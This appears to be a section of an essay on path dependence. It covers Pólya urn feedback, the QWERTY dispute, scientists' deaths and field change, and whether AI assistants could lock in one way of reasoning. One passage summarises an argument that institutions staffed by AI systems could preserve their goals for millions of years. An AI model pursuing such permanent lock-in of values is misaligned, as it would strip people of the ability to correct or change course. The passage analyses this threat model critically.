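### How strong the feedback has to be

An urn can model this. It starts with one red ball, for lists, and one black ball, for cases. Each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Once the urn holds three red balls and one black, the next draw has a 75 percent chance of being red. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but nobody can predict where. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

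Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe what happens when popularity counts for more or less than this. In a common version,

chance of red = red^β / (red^β + black^β),

where "red" and "black" are the numbers of balls and β is the strength of the feedback.

| β | Chance of red with 3 red, 1 black | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
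| 0.5 | 63% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 75% | Lasting shares that depend on chance |
| 2 | 90% | One colour wins every draw after some point |

When β is 2, the first colour drawn is also drawn every time afterwards in 54 percent of runs. Chance matters less if the urn starts with many balls. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* shows that under strong feedback, a colour with 52 percent of the balls in a large urn will very probably never fall back to 51 percent.

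Suppose black is the better method and has twice the weight of red at equal numbers. When β is 1, black's share approaches 100 percent whatever happened early on. When β is 2, red can win. Red comes up every time in about 10 percent of runs, and it wins some of the others as well. So people copying popular methods isn't enough for lock-in. Popularity has to help a method more than in proportion to its share. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that such feedback can barely be measured in real systems, and it would be even harder to measure for ways of reasoning.

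### Did the worse keyboard win?

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) argued that people use it because of its history, not because it is the best layout. As Puffert explains David's account, QWERTY was designed partly to stop the keys from jamming on an early type of typewriter that soon went out of use. But typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, did better in some experiments, but few typists ever adopted it.

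Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that those experiments were dubious. They cited other studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most, and concluded that retraining typists would never pay. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) called the evidence for the QWERTY story "cooked".

A better method may not be worth switching to. If Dvorak is 4 percent faster than QWERTY, someone who types for three hours a day saves about seven minutes. If relearning takes her 80 hours, she needs nearly three years of work to get the time back. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that an outcome isn't inefficient if fixing it would take more effort than it saves. That seems right for her, but a child learning to type has no old habit to lose and will still learn QWERTY because the keyboards around her use it.

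They also argued more generally that if people can see that B will end up better than A, somebody can profit by promoting it. The owner of B could sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. Puffert replies that in the interesting cases, people can't tell which option will turn out better until it is too late.

Much of the QWERTY dispute depends on whether typewriter makers trained typists themselves, which is not known. If they did, a rival layout could have competed, and QWERTY probably won on merit. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that makers could have trained typists, but gave no evidence that they did. They also inferred from fierce competition between makers that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout, but makers would have behaved the same way if they were just following the supply of trained typists.

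Two papers by Neil Kay suggest that each side may be partly right, since a design that prevails by accident can still be a good one. *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) found strong support for the claim that QWERTY was path dependent. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

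According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for inferior products that lasted in laboratory markets and found none. But players in these markets can count their winnings, which makes a bad product much easier to spot than a bad way of choosing a care home. If economists can't agree on whether an inferior keyboard won, even though anyone can time how fast people type, they are unlikely to prove that an inferior way of reasoning did.

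### From keyboards to methods of inquiry

David thought a technique lasts when its parts have to fit together, when it becomes more valuable as more people use it, and when people can't easily recover what they have invested in it. A method of reasoning can meet all three conditions.

Someone who has decided by lists for twenty years is practised at it, and at first she'd be clumsy at anything else. Other people also expect her to use lists. The professors at Utrecht complained that students of the new philosophy wouldn't understand the terms in traditional books. Marta would have a similar problem if the hospital's staff couldn't follow a reason that didn't fit their form. The hospital could print a new form, but the new form would have to suit staff trained on the old one. When those staff retire, their replacements have to learn the form already in use. Railways have kept their track gauge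 for a similar reason, because any new track or wheels must fit what is already there.

Unlike a keyboard layout, a method of inquiry also influences who gets to judge it. Suppose reviewers use either method A or method B. Each accepts 60 percent of the papers that use her own method and 40 percent of the others, and the people whose papers are accepted become the next reviewers. At the start, 60 percent of reviewers use A. If authors learn their methods elsewhere, and half of them use each, A's share of reviewers drops to 52 percent after one round and soon returns to 50. But if authors learn from the reviewers, so that A's share of papers matches its share of reviewers, that share climbs to 90 percent in ten rounds. The reviewers are equally biased in both cases, but their bias does limited damage as long as people trained elsewhere keep submitting papers.

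Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy is also weaker here. Nobody owns the practice of talking to families who have faced the same decision, so nobody can profit from subsidising it until it catches on.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the small fields in which each had worked with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Software grouped papers into fields by subject, so a researcher could belong to an eminent scientist's field without having worked with them.

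After a star researcher died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field and everyone else published 8.6 percent more, relative to the comparison fields. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most cited work, with about 38 percent more papers in the top 1 percent for citations. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the field before. They took up its mainstream questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere.

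Few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer newcomers seem to have arrived where a star's collaborators held influential positions or the field was close-knit, but most of these differences are statistically weak and may have other causes.

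These findings only partly support Planck. The effect came mostly from the deaths of stars who were relatively young, whereas Planck would presumably have expected the deaths of older scientists to matter more. The newcomers didn't overturn the accepted ideas in their new fields. They also didn't publish more in total, so they had shifted their effort from other subjects. Earlier studies had also found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

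The study shows that dominance can discourage challengers even when nobody forbids them, and that change may depend on outsiders. But it measured topics and citations, and a biologist who moves to a new topic may keep the same standards of evidence. If one way of reasoning prevailed in every field, newcomers from other fields would already share it.

### Could a method last for millions of years?

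Institutions usually change as members die and their successors see things differently. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove this source of change. Software doesn't age and people can copy it exactly, so whoever controlled the most capable systems might make one set of values last for an extremely long time.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman work out how this might happen in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. An institution would first store a detailed record of its goals in several digital copies and compare them regularly. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is

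3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03 percent,

and extra copies reduce it further. The institution would then staff itself with AI systems that pursue the recorded goals, and replace any that had drifted. If no rival could overthrow it, Finnveden and colleagues argue, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that developers can reliably give such systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

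Their argument covers institutions and values in general, but a method of correcting errors is a special case because, unlike loyalty to a ruler, it is supposed to respond to discoveries about the world. Preserving such a method might be good. For example, a rule that researchers must publish their results and let others repeat the work leaves almost every conclusion open. MacAskill himself wants societies to keep exploring moral ideas before they settle on any.

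A flawed method would be worse than a flawed belief that lasted as long, because it would also make other mistakes harder to find. An institution that recognised only statistical evidence would review its own record using statistics, so it would miss any failure that nobody had counted, including failures caused by relying on statistics.

An institution with a very bad method of reasoning would probably not survive. It would have to understand disease, machinery and its rivals well enough to stay in power, so its method would need to work at least on those questions. Flaws could last on questions where mistakes carry no penalty, including many moral ones. Digital storage also preserves alternative methods. Renaissance readers learned from Archimedes long after his death, and a future society could learn any method that people had written down, though it might be harder to use with no practitioners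 left to teach it.

I think the best reason for doubt is that the argument depends on somebody powerful wanting to keep the method unchanged. Nobody guards the list of pros and cons or restores it from a master copy. If it became dominant by accident, it could do a lot of harm over several generations, but the argument that a method could stay dominant for millions of years wouldn't apply to it.

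### What holds an assistant's style in place

AI assistants themselves are easy to replace. Marta can switch to another company's in a minute, without retraining, and developers release new models far more often than anyone redesigns a keyboard. Competition should also help, because a company owns its assistant and could profit from one that reasoned better, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

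But it could do so only if customers noticed the difference, and they rate an answer when they read it, not a year after her father moves. The replacements may also inherit the old habits, just as railways still use an early nineteenth-century gauge although all the equipment from that time has been retired. There are few large suppliers, and competing companies share much of the text their models first learn from. Fortier and colleagues traced the ideas that models repeat mostly to that text.

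Users' dislike of AI style works against lock-in, as the decline of "delve" suggests, because it gives developers a reason to change whatever people recognise. But developers may remove the bullet points and stock phrases and leave the order of the questions alone, because hardly anyone complains about that.

Schools could matter more than any of this. If pupils learn to reason with an assistant, and teachers mark their work by the standards it suggests, then pupils will be authors learning from their judges, as in the case where method A took over. Schools could also deliberately teach several methods. At present, the forces against persistence look strong enough to change products and wording but weak against the underlying method.

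### Remedies and their evidence

The easiest remedy is for Marta to write down her own view before she opens the assistant. This gives her practice and something to compare with the assistant's answer. The evidence that this protects her is weak. People who worked longer on puzzles before asking for help improved more, but that is only a correlation, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment people picked up an algorithm's bias even though they always answered first.

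Hints have better support, mainly from the Turkish school trial of a tutoring version of ChatGPT. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* adds a weaker comparison. People who chose to ask for answers scored 11 points lower on the final fractions problems than on their pretest, while those who chose to ask for hints scored 5 points higher. Hints may help people keep a skill but still spread the tool's style of reasoning. For example, the hint "Have you listed your options?" teaches people to reason by listing options. "How would you go about this?" would be safer, but many people would find it annoying.

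Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three assistants gives good advice 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78 percent

of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, and Marta has read three answers for nothing. She may also feel surer than she should because they agree. Today's models are probably somewhere in between, and she would do better to replace one of them with her cousin.

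Developers could try to train models for variety, but Rios-Sialer reviews the methods and finds none reliable. The most obvious is to raise the "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, but this adds more incoherence than novelty. Changing such settings also doesn't restore the variety that later stages of training remove. Methods for choosing more varied training data or representing several sets of values are still early proposals. It is also easy to train for the wrong kind of variety. Preventing lock-in requires variety in the method of reasoning, and a model can vary its vocabulary widely while expressing the same idea.

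A little deliberate variety could keep an alternative method in use. Take the urn model with strong feedback (β = 2), and suppose that one choice in ten is made by a fair coin flip, regardless of popularity. The dominant method then settles at about 95 percent instead of 100, which leaves one person in twenty using the other method and able to teach it if circumstances changed. Adding some variety in this way seems more realistic than trying to make everyone reason differently.

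Nobody will know which remedies work without long randomized trials. Developers are in the best position to run them because they can already give different versions of an assistant to different users. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group, which is a small number for these companies. The hard part is testing people months later without the assistant, which users would have to agree to. Outside researchers should have the data, since a company has little reason to publicise bad news about its own product. Assigning versions to individuals would also miss any effect that spreads from person to person. To measure such effects, researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns, which would make the trial much larger and slower.

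### When one standard is better

Preserving a variety of reasoning methods harms some people, who may get nothing in return. If a developer gives some users a less effective method to keep it in use, those users make worse decisions for everyone else's benefit. Few patients would accept a less effective treatment from a doctor for that reason.

Shared standards can be valuable even when they aren't the best available. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than the one most railways use, but a train that can run on neighbouring railways is more useful than a slightly better train that can't. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a young research field in a similar way, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's results. The prospect of shaping a field may also encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one.

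The case for a standard is strongest where people have to combine or compare their work, and weakest where they are still searching for a better method. A hospital could therefore ask every family to record on the same form what they decided, how they decided it and how things turned out, without telling anyone how to decide. The records would be weaker evidence than a trial because families would choose their own methods, but after a few years they would give people like Marta something close to a score.
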